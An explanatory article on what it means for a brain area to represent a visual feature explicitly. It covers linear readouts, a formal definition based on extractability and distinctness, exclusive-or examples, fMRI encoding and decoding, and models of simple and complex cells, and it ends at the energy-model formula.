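# What it means for a brain area to represent a feature explicitly

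## What does it mean to say that a brain area represents something?

When neuroscientists say that a brain area represents a feature, they mean that activity in the area stands for that feature. A feature is any property of a stimulus that can take different values, such as the orientation of an edge or the direction in which a ball is moving. The usual evidence comes from showing an animal many stimuli, recording from neurons in the area, and finding that their responses change with the feature. The responses then carry information about the feature, which means that the two are statistically dependent.

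For vision, this evidence is too easy to find. The signals leaving the eye carry almost all the information the brain will get from an image, including which object is in it, but few researchers would say that the eye represents chairs or faces. Vision scientists therefore often speak of *explicit* representation. One definition requires that an area carry a feature in a form distinct from that in other areas, and that a simple operation be enough to extract it.

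### How physiologists measure a neuron's response

Neurons send signals over a distance as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre, the axon. To get a firing rate, the experimenter counts the spikes in a window of time after the stimulus appears and divides by the window's length. This discards the exact timing of the spikes, but the loss seems to be small, at least for objects. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that cutting a 200-millisecond window into slices of less than 50 milliseconds yields little extra information about which object an animal saw.

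A visual neuron's receptive field is the small region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can influence its firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported the classic measurements in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They recorded from cells in the cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen, and marked where light raised or suppressed each cell's firing. In the retina and the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, receptive fields are concentric: light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. A slit of light sweeping across such a field therefore has about the same effect whatever its orientation. Many cortical cells instead had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight borders. Turning a well-placed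 slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish these cells' responses.

Physiologists summarise this kind of selectivity in a tuning curve, which Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against a stimulus parameter. For orientation the curve is typically bell-shaped. A simulation study, *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, uses this formula, with values in line with recordings from the primary visual cortex of primates:

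g(s) = 1 + 19 · exp(2 · [cos(π(s − φ)/90) − 1])

Here s is the orientation of the edge in degrees, φ is the neuron's preferred orientation, the one at which it fires fastest, and g is the firing rate in spikes per second. The neuron fires 20 spikes per second at its preferred orientation, about 8 when the edge is 30 degrees off, about 2 at 60 degrees, and close to 1 at 90 degrees.

A tuning curve shows average responses. The same stimulus gives a different spike count on each trial, and for neurons in the primary visual cortex the variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean, so a cell that averages 20 spikes will often give 16 or 24. According to *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* (2023), stimulus contrast, preceding stimuli and the animal's own movements also change the curve itself, sometimes scaling all of it up or down. A single firing rate is therefore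 ambiguous. A rate of 8 spikes per second could come from an edge tilted 30 degrees to the left of the preferred orientation, an edge tilted 30 degrees to the right, or a fainter edge at exactly the preferred orientation.

### Two routes from the eye

In a single glimpse, roughly 100 million photoreceptors in each eye catch the light, and about a million retinal ganglion cells carry the resulting signal to the brain (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007, *Untangling invariant object recognition*). The ganglion cells' axons run to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) of the thalamus. From there, most of the signal goes to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. According to the textbook chapter *Cortical Representation*, V1 has about 150 million neurons, compared with about a million in the LGN.

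V1 is one of more than twenty areas of the cortex that receive strong visual input. Anatomists tell areas apart by their connections, their structure under the microscope and their maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. These criteria work well for V1 but less well for later visual areas. DiCarlo and colleagues think it is unclear whether the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the pathway that processes form, is one area or several.

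That route runs from V1 to V2, then V4, then the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each stage starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the retina, activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT. The typical IT neuron responds to moderately complex combinations of shapes. If it responds more strongly to one object than another, such as a chair than a car, it often still does when the objects change position or size. This is much less true of V1 neurons.

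Information about motion takes another route, from V1 to the middle temporal area (MT) and then to the medial superior temporal area (MST). Only about 15% of V1 neurons are direction-selective, meaning they respond well to movement in one direction and poorly to movement in the opposite direction. The share is about 85% in MT and 90% in MST, according to the review *Auditory and Visual Motion Processing and Integration in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*. Receptive fields also grow along this route. V1 and MT neurons respond to motion within a small patch of the visual field. *Modeling the development of cortical responses in primate dorsal ("where") pathway* (2023) reports that MST neurons, which get their main input from MT, have fields from about 15 to 100 degrees across, and that many respond selectively to expansion or rotation of the whole scene. Such patterns arise when the observer moves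 and help show where the observer is heading.

Both routes are simplifications. Fibres also run backwards from later areas to earlier ones, and *Distinct temporal dynamics of judging scene-relative object motion and estimating heading* (2025) reviews work reporting that some motion signals go straight from the LGN to MT, bypassing V1. The order still holds well enough to call an area upstream of those it sends input to and downstream of those it receives input from. Most of the evidence comes from monkeys and cats, and the match with human areas is closer for V1 than for IT.

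### The retina already has the information

Information theory puts a limit on what any of these areas can add. Write S for the image, R for the output of the retina and X for the activity of some later area. The mutual information I(S; R) measures how far knowing R reduces uncertainty about S. If X depends on the image only by way of R, then

I(S; X) ≤ I(S; R)

This is the data processing inequality. Kriegeskorte and Kievit conclude from it in *Representational geometry* that the retina has all the information about visual stimuli that any brain region has. deCharms and Zador (2000) write in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* that, in the senses generally, information can only change form or get lost after the sensory surface. A person's stored knowledge of chairs helps in interpreting the image, but it adds no new information about what is in front of the eyes right now.

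DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two faces, which they call Joe and Sam, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. Each image is 120 by 120 pixels, so it can be treated as a list of 14,400 brightness values, or one point in a space of 14,400 dimensions. All the images of Joe together form a curved surface in that space, and Sam's images form another. The two surfaces are badly tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled up together. They never cross, though, so the pixel values are in principle always enough to tell which face is shown. The output of the retina is tangled in much the same way, because each ganglion cell responds to little more than the light at one spot.

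If carrying information were enough for representing, the retina would represent Joe. Some researchers do use the word this way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, describes a permissive usage, common in machine learning, in which any internal state that depends on something represents it. The review gives the example of a person's heart rate, which in this usage represents their excitement. Researchers disagree about what else "representation" should require, but the permissive usage cannot explain what IT contributes to recognising a face, because by that standard the retina already represents the face.

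### Information and format

The format of the information changes between the retina and IT. The idea goes back at least to David Marr (1982), whose book *Vision* defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, plus the rules by which it does so. He uses numerals as an example. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, which break it into 3 tens and 7 ones, and 100101 in binary, which breaks it into 32 + 4 + 1. In Roman numerals it is XXXVII. All three specify the number exactly, so anyone who knows the rules can convert one into another.

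Arabic, binary and Roman numerals differ in what a reader can get from them quickly. In Arabic numerals, 1000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten because it is a one followed by zeros. This is hard to see in binary, where the same number is 1111101000. Binary instead makes powers of two easy to recognize, such as 1024, which is written 10000000000. The format also affects arithmetic, since multiplying is straightforward in Arabic or binary notation and difficult in Roman. Marr concluded that every representation involves a trade-off, because making some information explicit pushes other information into the background, where it may be quite hard to recover.

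So the retina can contain the identity of an object in roughly the way that the numeral 1024 contains the fact that it is a power of two. But "easy to see" means easy for a person who has learned to read numerals, and there is no such person in the brain to read the spikes. To apply Marr's idea to a brain area, we have to specify what reads the area's activity and how much computation that reader can do.

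### Reading out a population

The thing to be read is the activity of many neurons together. If an area has N neurons, then each image produces N firing rates, r₁ to r_N. This list is a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The standard choice of reader is a linear readout. It multiplies each rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold θ:

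w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N > θ

The answer is yes if the total exceeds the threshold and no otherwise. Geometrically, the readout divides the space in two with a flat boundary, which is a line for two neurons, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more.

Two neurons are enough to show what this can and cannot do. Suppose that both have the tuning curve given earlier, and that neuron A responds best to vertical edges and neuron B to horizontal ones. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that a faint edge drives each neuron at a quarter of the rate of a high-contrast edge. The task is to tell whether an edge is closer to vertical than to horizontal. The average rates, rounded, are these:

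| Edge | Rate of A | Rate of B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° from vertical, high contrast | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 30° from vertical, faint | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60° from vertical, high contrast | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 60° from vertical, faint | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

Neuron A alone cannot do the task, because it fires at 2 spikes per second for a faint edge near vertical and also for a high-contrast edge near horizontal. A weight of +1 on A, a weight of −1 on B and a threshold of zero give the right answer in all four cases.

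A different task for the same neurons is to distinguish a 45-degree edge from exactly vertical or horizontal ones, again at either contrast. At high contrast, the 45-degree edge produces the rates (3.6, 3.6). A vertical edge produces (20, 1.3) at high contrast and (5, 0.3) when faint, and a horizontal edge produces the same pairs with the numbers swapped. The midpoint between the faint vertical and horizontal edges is about (2.7, 2.7), and the midpoint between the high-contrast ones is about (10.7, 10.7). A straight line with all four of these edges on one side must also have both midpoints and everything between them on that side, including (3.6, 3.6). No choice of weights and threshold can therefore separate the 45-degree edge from the others.

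The two rates still carry the information. Dividing A's rate by B's gives 1 for the 45-degree edge at any contrast, and about 15 or one fifteenth for the others, but division is not a weighted sum. The retina's responses to Joe and Sam present the same problem on a vastly larger scale. No hyperplane separates the two tangled surfaces, although some more complicated boundary would. In IT, by contrast, weighted sums over a few hundred neurons identify objects well across changes in position and size, according to DiCarlo and colleagues.

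### Why a weighted sum?

The main reason for choosing this reader is that it resembles a neuron. A cortical cell receives input through synapses of different strengths, some excitatory and some inhibitory. To a first approximation, it adds up these inputs and fires when the total is high enough. DiCarlo and Cox describe a linear classifier the same way, as a thresholded sum over weighted synapses that a single plausible processing step could carry out. If a linear readout of an area succeeds, one more neuron with the right connections could signal the feature. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, call linearly decodable information explicit because downstream neurons could plausibly read it out in a single step.

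A linear readout is also practical because it has few numbers to fit. For 200 neurons, there are 201, the weights and the threshold. More flexible decoders tend to need far more data than a recording session provides.

Some restriction on the decoder is necessary in any case. Without one, the test would again be a test for information, and the retina would pass it for every object a person can recognise. Baker and colleagues observe that the rest of that person's brain is a decoder powerful enough to extract objects from retinal signals. They compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, whose contents are available only to someone with the key and the means to use it.

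The weighted sum may not be exactly the right restriction. Baker and colleagues note that it could be too strict, because single neurons can compute some nonlinear functions of their inputs, so a downstream neuron might still be able to read out a feature that fails the linear test. It could also be too generous, because a real neuron connects to only a small fraction of the cells in an upstream area, while a fitted readout may draw on every cell in the recording. Besides weighted sums, Kriegeskorte and Kievit count a property as explicit if it can be read out by a radial basis function, a unit whose response depends on how close the population's activity comes to one particular pattern.

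## What are the two parts of the definition of explicit representation?

The definition has two parts. The first is *extractability*, which means that a simple operation on the area's signals is enough to obtain the feature. The second is *distinctness*, which means that the area carries the feature in a form that other areas, especially upstream ones, do not. Vision scientists tend to state one condition and assume the other, so this definition combines parts of their usage rather than following any one standard text.

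Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, come close to giving both parts of the definition. They deny that the retina represents faces and houses explicitly, even though a flexible enough decoder could tell them apart there, because an explicit representation arises only after nonlinear steps across several stages of the visual system. A powerful decoder would carry out those steps itself, and the experimenter would then attribute the decoder's computation to the retina. Their remedy is to use only linear decoders, which amounts to requiring extractability. They also hold that the explicit representation is missing from the retina and appears later, which is a claim about distinctness.

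Other researchers also describe distinctness as a contrast with earlier stages. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, which compares people's judgements of speed with the best possible ones, notes that V1 and MT seem to explicitly represent some variables that earlier areas represent only implicitly. The Gallant Lab, which maps the human cortex with brain imaging, says that every cortical area explicitly represents some information that is only implicit in its input.

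### From "no further processing" to a single step

Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch used the distinction in their work on visual consciousness. *The Problem of Consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2002, updated from a 1992 essay) defines an explicit representation as something "symbolized without further processing". An implicit representation contains the same information but needs more processing to make it explicit. Their example is a television screen showing a face. The coloured dots and their locations are explicit, but the face is only implicit in the pattern they form. When a viewer sees the face, they argue, some neurons in the viewer's brain must in some sense symbolise it by firing.

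Koch later described the difference as one of logical depth, which in computer science is roughly the amount of computation it takes to produce an object from its shortest description. A post on a reader's blog, *2.1 The machinery of the cerebral cortex (3)*, quotes Koch as writing that an explicit representation has more logical depth because it is in essence the summation of all the implicit information. An explicit representation takes more computation to produce but usually contains less information than the implicit one, so "summation" cannot mean that it keeps everything. For example, we can't infer the colour of most of the dots from a neuron that fires for a face.

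The same blog post fairly objects to calling a cell's activity explicit without saying what it is explicit about. One of Koch's examples is a neuron in monkey IT that responds best to bearded people seen from the side. The neuron may represent "bearded man seen from the side" explicitly while also contributing to an implicit representation of Uncle Joe, who has a beard. The television screen is likewise explicit about dots and implicit about faces. So whether an area's code is explicit always depends on which feature is meant.

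"Without further processing" is also too strict to use as a test, because any neuron that receives a signal processes it, even if only by adding it to other signals. Later definitions therefore allow one step. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defines an explicit representation as one whose format lets biological neurons decode the content in a single step. The thresholded weighted sum that DiCarlo and Cox describe is one such step. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) adds a condition about wiring. If linear decoding works, a downstream neuron could read out the information, provided that it receives input from a large enough portion of the population.

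Allowing a processing step changes what physiologists should look for. If no processing were allowed, an explicit representation of a face would need at least one neuron that signals the face by itself. With one weighted sum allowed, a few hundred neurons can represent the face explicitly even if none of them does so alone. For this reason, Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, warn against confusing "implicit" with "distributed". They point to Apostolos Georgopoulos's work on the motor cortex, perhaps the best-known case of explicit motor representation, where one has to know the firing rates of a whole population of neurons to know how the animal's arm is moving.

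If the standard is a linear readout, information can be implicit in a single neuron, so their claim that implicit information always involves a population is not quite right. Suppose a neuron fires at 1 spike per second for slow motion, 8 for medium and 20 for fast. Its rate identifies the speed, but no single threshold separates medium from both of the others, so medium speed is implicit in its activity.

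### Input to what?

Some versions of the definition say that a simple operation on "the signals that serve as input" must be able to extract the feature. This phrase could mean either the signals that arrive at the area or the signals that the area sends on.

The *input reading* requires that the area be able to compute the feature from what it receives, while the *output reading* requires that the next area be able to read the feature from what this one sends. The ambiguity comes from how researchers divide up the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the usual practice of choosing a region X and calling everything before it the encoder and everything after it the decoder. If the researcher then turns to the next region, Y, the processing between X and Y moves from the decoder to the encoder, even though nothing in the brain has changed.

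Which area gets credit for a feature can depend on the reading. Suppose area A sends axons to area B, and one neuron in B has the right synaptic weights to compute a weighted sum of A's responses that signals the feature. On the output reading, A represents the feature explicitly, because B can compute it from A's responses in one step. On the input reading, B meets the condition, because it computes the feature in one step from its input.

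The two readings also rule out different things. The input reading excludes features that would take many steps to compute from an area's inputs. If V1 received only the output of the LGN and had time for only one step, it could not explicitly represent the identity of a face under this reading. If an experiment showed that V1 did signal identity, that would be evidence that it had another source of input or processed its input in several steps. But the input reading concerns only what an area could compute, so an area could satisfy it even if none of its neurons responded to the feature.

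The output reading excludes that case, since it requires the feature to be readable from the area's own activity. It also excludes activity that never leaves the area. deCharms and Zador imagine two MT neurons that respond identically to every stimulus, so recordings from them carry the same information about motion. One has no axon, so its spikes cannot influence any other cell. They conclude that if this neuron represents anything, it does so only for the experimenter. On the output reading, an experimenter should count only the neurons whose signals reach the next stage, but most recordings do not show which neurons these are.

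The output reading is the natural one to formalise because it fits both the linear-readout test and the single-step definition. It does not require any downstream neuron to read the feature. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that people who call linearly decodable information "explicit" tacitly assume that downstream neurons use it. Thomson and Piccinini count signals as sensory representations only if the system uses them to guide behaviour. The signals must also carry information about something outside the system, and similar signals must map systematically onto similar external states.

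### A formal version

*Readout Representation* (2025) builds the reader into the definition of representation. In this account, an internal state h represents s if and only if

s = π(h)

where π is the chosen readout. It does not matter what caused h. This makes room for error: if a stimulus x produces the state h, and π(h) differs from the true value for x, then h misrepresents s. But the definition by itself sets no limit on how powerful π can be, so the retina could still count as representing faces.

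To set a limit, we can fix a decoder class D, which is the set of readouts that the test allows. D could contain all linear readouts, for example. Let r_A be the list of firing rates in area A, and let F be the feature. Each readout g in D turns r_A into a guess about F. The best accuracy that the class can achieve is

E_D(F, A) = max over g in D of P[g(r_A) = F]

where P is the probability that the guess is right. The two conditions are then

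- Extractability: E_D(F, A) ≥ τ
- Distinctness: E_D(F, A) > E_D(F, U)

Here τ is an accuracy that counts as high for the task, and U is the combined responses of all the upstream areas.

The experimenter cannot try every readout on an unlimited number of trials, so in practice E is the accuracy of a readout that the experimenter fits to one set of trials and tests on a separate set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the example of telling cats from dogs. If a decoder learns from one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog, and the test uses new recordings of responses to the same two pictures, it should succeed even in the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. Adding more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in the test, because a linear decoder has one weight for every recorded channel and can fit the peculiarities of a large set of pictures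 without picking up anything common to cats. The test therefore has to use pictures of cats and dogs that were not used in the fitting.

A measured accuracy between chance and perfection is still hard to interpret. The errors may arise because no flat boundary separates cats from dogs in the area's activity, or because the recording was noisy or missed most of the neurons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that this ambiguity is typical in practice. A comparison between two areas has the same problem, because a larger or cleaner sample from one area can raise its E even if both areas represent the feature in the same format.

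The upstream areas have to be put together for a different reason. Imagine a screen with two spots, each of which is bright or dark with equal probability, independently of the other. The feature is whether both are bright. One upstream area signals only the left spot and another signals only the right. A readout of either area alone can do no better than 3 out of 4 cases, by always answering no, for instance. Now let a third area receive a copy of both signals and do nothing else. A weighted sum of its two responses gets all four cases right:

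x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a bright spot and 0 for a dark one. The third area beats each of its suppliers, but it has only collected their signals in one place. The same weighted sum works just as well on the two upstream areas together, so the third area fails the test for distinctness, as it should.

The formal condition is narrower than the phrase "in a distinct form". It requires an improvement in accuracy, but two areas can have the same accuracy while their codes differ in other ways. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make a similar point about the geometry of response patterns. Many arrangements let a decoder discriminate two classes of stimuli, but they can differ in which individual items lie close together and in how responses vary along continuous properties. Studying these differences requires other measures besides E.

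Distinctness is also unusual because it is a relation between areas. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) proposes dimensions for describing representations, such as whether a response is sensitive or specific to a feature, or invariant to other features. These dimensions relate a neural response to features and to its downstream effects. A researcher could establish all of them for a neuron in IT without knowing whether the neurons that provide its input already have the same properties.

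### Why distinctness has to concern format

It is tempting to think that an area is distinct if it has more information about the feature than the areas before it. The data processing inequality makes this impossible when the comparison includes all of the area's inputs. Just as no later area can have more information about the image than the retina, area A can have no more information about F than its combined inputs U:

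I(F; A) ≤ I(F; U)

If distinctness required more information, no area would ever be distinct from its inputs.

U has to include all of the area's inputs, because an area can easily have more information than any one area that sends it signals. If some motion signals reach MT without passing through V1, for example, MT could have information about motion that V1 lacks. U also has to include feedback from later areas and any activity the area retains from a moment before.

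This affects how to interpret comparisons between brain regions. If a linear decoder does better on a later region than on an earlier one, the later region has more information *that a linear decoder can use*. Naselaris and colleagues write that significantly higher decoding accuracy in one region than in others justifies concluding that the region contains relatively more information about the feature. That cannot be literally true when the comparison is with the region's combined inputs, because a region cannot contain more information about the stimulus than it receives through them.

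The same argument works for accuracy. Suppose first that D contains every possible readout, and that area A transforms its inputs by some function h, so that r_A = h(r_U). Any readout g of A can be turned into a readout of the inputs by applying h first and g afterwards:

g(r_A) = g(h(r_U))

D contains every readout, including this one, so whatever accuracy a decoder achieves on A, some decoder also achieves on U. E_D(F, A) therefore can never exceed E_D(F, U), and no area passes the test for distinctness. Noise inside A does not help A pass, because random variation can only make the guesses worse.

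Now suppose that D contains only linear readouts. If area A also does nothing but take weighted sums, we can write r_A = M r_U, where M is the table of synaptic weights. A weighted sum of A's responses, with weights w, is then

w · r_A = w · (M r_U) = (Mᵀw) · r_U

which is just another weighted sum of the inputs. Again the decoder does no better on A than on U. For an area to be distinct with respect to linear readouts, it must therefore do something nonlinear. A neuron's threshold is nonlinear, because a cell that receives too little excitation stays silent and cannot fire at a negative rate.

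The Gallant Lab describes the information in each cortical area as a nonlinear sum of the information in all the areas that supply it, and uses this connection to infer that each area makes explicit something that was implicit in its input. This is almost certain to be true of some feature. The value of any nonlinear function that a neuron computes from its inputs is itself a property of the stimulus, and it is trivially easy to read from that neuron. The definition becomes informative when a researcher first chooses a feature that is meaningful or that an animal needs, and then finds the stage at which that feature becomes easy to read.

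### The exclusive-or example

The smallest example of a change in format uses the two spots from before. This time the feature is whether there is an edge between them, meaning that one is bright and the other is dark, in either order. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

The upstream area has two units, x₁ for the left spot and x₂ for the right. A linear readout that was right in all four cases would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ that satisfied these conditions:

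- both dark, so no edge: 0 ≤ θ
- only the left bright, so an edge: w₁ > θ
- only the right bright, so an edge: w₂ > θ
- both bright, so no edge: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The two middle conditions together imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. Some choices satisfy three of the four conditions. For example, setting both weights to 1 and the threshold to 0.5 gives the wrong answer only when both spots are bright.

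The next area has copies of the same two units and a third unit for their product, x₃ = x₁x₂. This unit is active only when both spots are bright. A single neuron could compute it by adding x₁ and x₂ and firing if the total exceeds 1.5. A readout of this area can give x₃ a weight of −2, which cancels the error:

| Left spot x₁ | Right spot x₂ | Edge? | x₁ + x₂ | Product x₃ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
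| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the last column gives the right answer every time. For linear readouts, E has gone from 0.75 to 1.

The third unit does not change the amount of information, because its value follows from the other two. An edge is present in two of the four equally likely cases, so whether there is an edge is exactly 1 bit of information. The two original units determine this, so they already carry the full bit.

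The example also shows why τ has to be well above chance. Guessing would be right half the time, while the best linear readout of the upstream area would be right 75% of the time, failing in one of the four cases. If beating chance were enough, the edge would count as extractable from the upstream area too.

### Why neither condition is enough alone

Distinctness separates the stage at which a feature becomes easy to read from the stages that pass it on. If we required only extractability, a fourth area that copied the three units exactly would also represent the edge explicitly, and so would every further copy. This is reasonable in one sense, since a neuron connected to any of these areas could read out the edge, but we couldn't tell which area made the edge easy to read. The LGN is roughly such a copy. Its cells have concentric receptive fields like those of the retinal ganglion cells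 that drive them, so a small bright spot should be about as easy to read from the LGN as from the retina.

If we required only a distinct form, an area could qualify by making a feature harder to read. Imagine an area with two units, y₁ and y₂. The first copies the left spot, and the second is active when there is an edge:

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ XOR x₂

The edge is now as easy to read as possible, because one unit signals it. The right spot was explicit upstream, where x₂ signalled it directly, but it is now difficult to read. A readout has to compute the exclusive-or of y₁ and y₂ to recover it from this area, and a linear readout can again get only 3 out of 4 cases right. The area carries the right spot in a form not found upstream, but a neuron taking a weighted sum can do less with it than before. Even these two units show Marr's trade-off, because the operation that makes the edge explicit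 also pushes the right spot into the background.

The formal condition for distinctness excludes this example, since accuracy for the right spot falls from 1 to 0.75. The definition still needs extractability as well, because an area could improve on its inputs by raising accuracy from 50% to 55%, yet a downstream neuron that relied on it would be wrong almost half the time.

### Comparing areas in the human brain

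Naselaris and colleagues discuss two ways to make such comparisons with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. A decoding model predicts stimulus features from the activity of many voxels, while an encoding model predicts the activity of each voxel from stimulus features.

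In one encoding study from their laboratory, people saw a long series of briefly flashed greyscale photographs of natural scenes. The researchers described each photograph by the responses of a large set of Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of light and dark stripes with a particular position, orientation and stripe width. The wavelets were phase-invariant, so their responses did not depend on exactly where the stripes fell within the patch. This description is a nonlinear function of the pixels. The researchers then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of wavelet responses that best matched each voxel's responses, and the resulting models accurately predicted how voxels in V1, V2 and V3 responded to new photographs.

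A later analysis of the same data added a second model, which described each photograph by its scene category. The two models predicted voxel activity equally well, but the wavelet model did so in early visual areas and the category model in higher areas. We would expect this pattern if the higher areas had converted the scenes into a new format, although scene category can also correlate with simpler visual properties that the wavelets do not capture.

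Decoding is convenient for comparing areas on one feature, because the measure of accuracy stays the same, but less so for comparing features within one area. A decoder for scene categories is scored by percent correct and a decoder for wavelet responses by correlation, and there is no obvious way to tell which is better. Encoding models all predict voxel activity, so their scores are comparable. Naselaris and colleagues add that decoding alone can never provide a complete list of what an area represents, because researchers could try to decode an unlimited number of features.

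A good encoding model does not by itself establish that a feature is extractable. Suppose that a voxel's activity is exactly the sum of two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is 0 or 1. An encoding model with a weight of 1 on each feature predicts the voxel perfectly, but when the activity is 1, we cannot tell which feature is present. A second voxel with a different mixture, such as f₁ − f₂, would let us recover f₁, because adding the two activities gives 2f₁. An encoding model expresses activity as a weighted sum of features, whereas extractability requires the feature to be a weighted sum of activities. This depends on having enough voxels with different mixtures and little enough noise. The Gallant Lab describes its encoding models as showing what each location in the cortex represents explicitly. Showing that a feature is explicit in the sense of a single-step readout would also require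 running the decoder.

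## Do simple and complex cells represent orientation explicitly?

Orientation is a good test case for the definition because physiologists know that it becomes easy to read somewhere between the LGN and the output of V1. V1 contains two kinds of orientation-tuned cells, simple and complex, and the simple cells probably provide input to the complex ones. We can therefore apply the definition twice, first comparing V1 with the LGN and then comparing complex cells with simple cells.

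### What Hubel and Wiesel found

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in the cat's visual cortex and classified 233 as simple and 70 as complex. Simple cells have receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between regions, so light over the whole receptive field does little or nothing. An experimenter who maps the regions with small spots can roughly predict the cell's response to any other shape. The response depends as much on an edge's position as on its orientation, and it usually drops sharply if the edge moves slightly off the border between two regions.

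Complex cells' responses to spots could not predict their responses to edges and bars. Spots often had no effect, or gave a mixed response wherever they fell in the field. One complex cell, with a field about 5 degrees by 16 degrees, fired when a vertical edge with its bright side on the left appeared anywhere along those 16 degrees. Another fired vigorously to a black horizontal bar anywhere in a field 5 degrees across, but not when the bar was tilted by more than 10 degrees. Complex cells are thus about as selective for orientation as simple cells, but much less selective for position.

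Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-step wiring scheme. In the first step, LGN cells whose excitatory centres lie along a straight line on the retina send axons to the same cortical cell, which becomes a simple cell. A slit of light along the line excites all of these LGN cells, while a slit across it excites only a few. In the second step, several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions excite one complex cell. An edge with that orientation anywhere in their combined field then excites at least one of the simple cells, which excites the complex cell.

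They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. A commentary, *Neural mechanisms for the generation of visual complex cells* (2001), describes later evidence from Martinez and Alonso for the step from simple to complex cells. The real circuit is more complicated. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* (Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the input to V1 cells comes from other cortical cells, and that fibres from the thalamus directly drive only a small part of the circuitry behind a receptive field.

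### Is orientation already explicit in the LGN?

If the first step of the scheme is right, a simple cell reads out the LGN linearly. A single step could then extract the feature "a bright vertical slit in exactly this place" from the LGN's output, so V1 would fail the test for distinctness for that feature.

The result changes if the feature is orientation regardless of position. A convenient stimulus is a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark bars whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Its phase is the position of the bars, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees for one full cycle. Shifting the grating by 180 degrees swaps the light and dark bars. The task is to tell vertical gratings from horizontal ones at every phase, with contrast and bar width held constant.

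If every LGN cell had a perfectly circular receptive field, no linear readout of LGN cells could always tell vertical gratings from horizontal ones. Each cell's response, averaged as a grating slides through a full cycle, would be the same for both orientations, because a circular field has the same profile along both axes. The average of any weighted sum of LGN cells would then also be the same for both. But a readout that was always right would need its sum to be above the threshold for every vertical grating and never above it for a horizontal one, which would make the vertical average higher.

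Real LGN fields are not perfect circles, so a readout might do somewhat better than this argument suggests. The argument also rules out only perfect performance, and a readout could still be right more often than not. But the argument depends only on the symmetry of each cell's field, so it holds even though LGN cells cannot fire at negative rates. A nonlinearity that comes before any cell has an elongated field is therefore not enough to make orientation explicit.

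### The standard models

Models of simple cells usually begin with a linear filter, which takes a weighted sum of the light intensities in a patch of the image. The weights are positive in the excitatory regions and negative in the inhibitory ones. Because this sum can be negative but a firing rate can't, models usually use two cells with opposite weights, as Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon describe in *Computational models of cortical visual processing*. One cell signals the positive part of the sum and the other signals the negative part. Each cell's output is half-wave rectified, meaning that it equals the cell's own weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*, uses half-squaring, which also squares the positive values.

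The filter describes many simple cells well. *Spatial summation in the receptive fields of simple cells* reports that most of them respond to gratings as if they summed light linearly. The experimenters showed the cells a stationary grating whose contrast varied over time, and they changed its phase. The size of many cells' responses varied as a sine wave with phase, and the grating had no effect at two phases 180 degrees apart.

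The linear model also clearly fails in some ways. Heeger and colleagues point out that a linear cell's response should keep growing in proportion to contrast, but real responses level off. Adding a second grating at right angles to the preferred one should not change a linear cell's response, since the second grating has no effect on its own, but it cuts a typical simple cell's response by about half. Their model accounts for both findings by dividing each cell's response by the pooled activity of many neighbouring cells, a step called normalization. If nearby cells share roughly the same divisor, normalization scales their responses together without changing which cell responds most, so it should do little harm to a readout that compares them.

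The standard model of a complex cell is the energy model. As Heeger's *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* describes it, the model squares the outputs of two linear filters and adds them. The filters have the same preferred orientation, but their phases are a quarter of a cycle apart:

E = f₀² + f₉₀²

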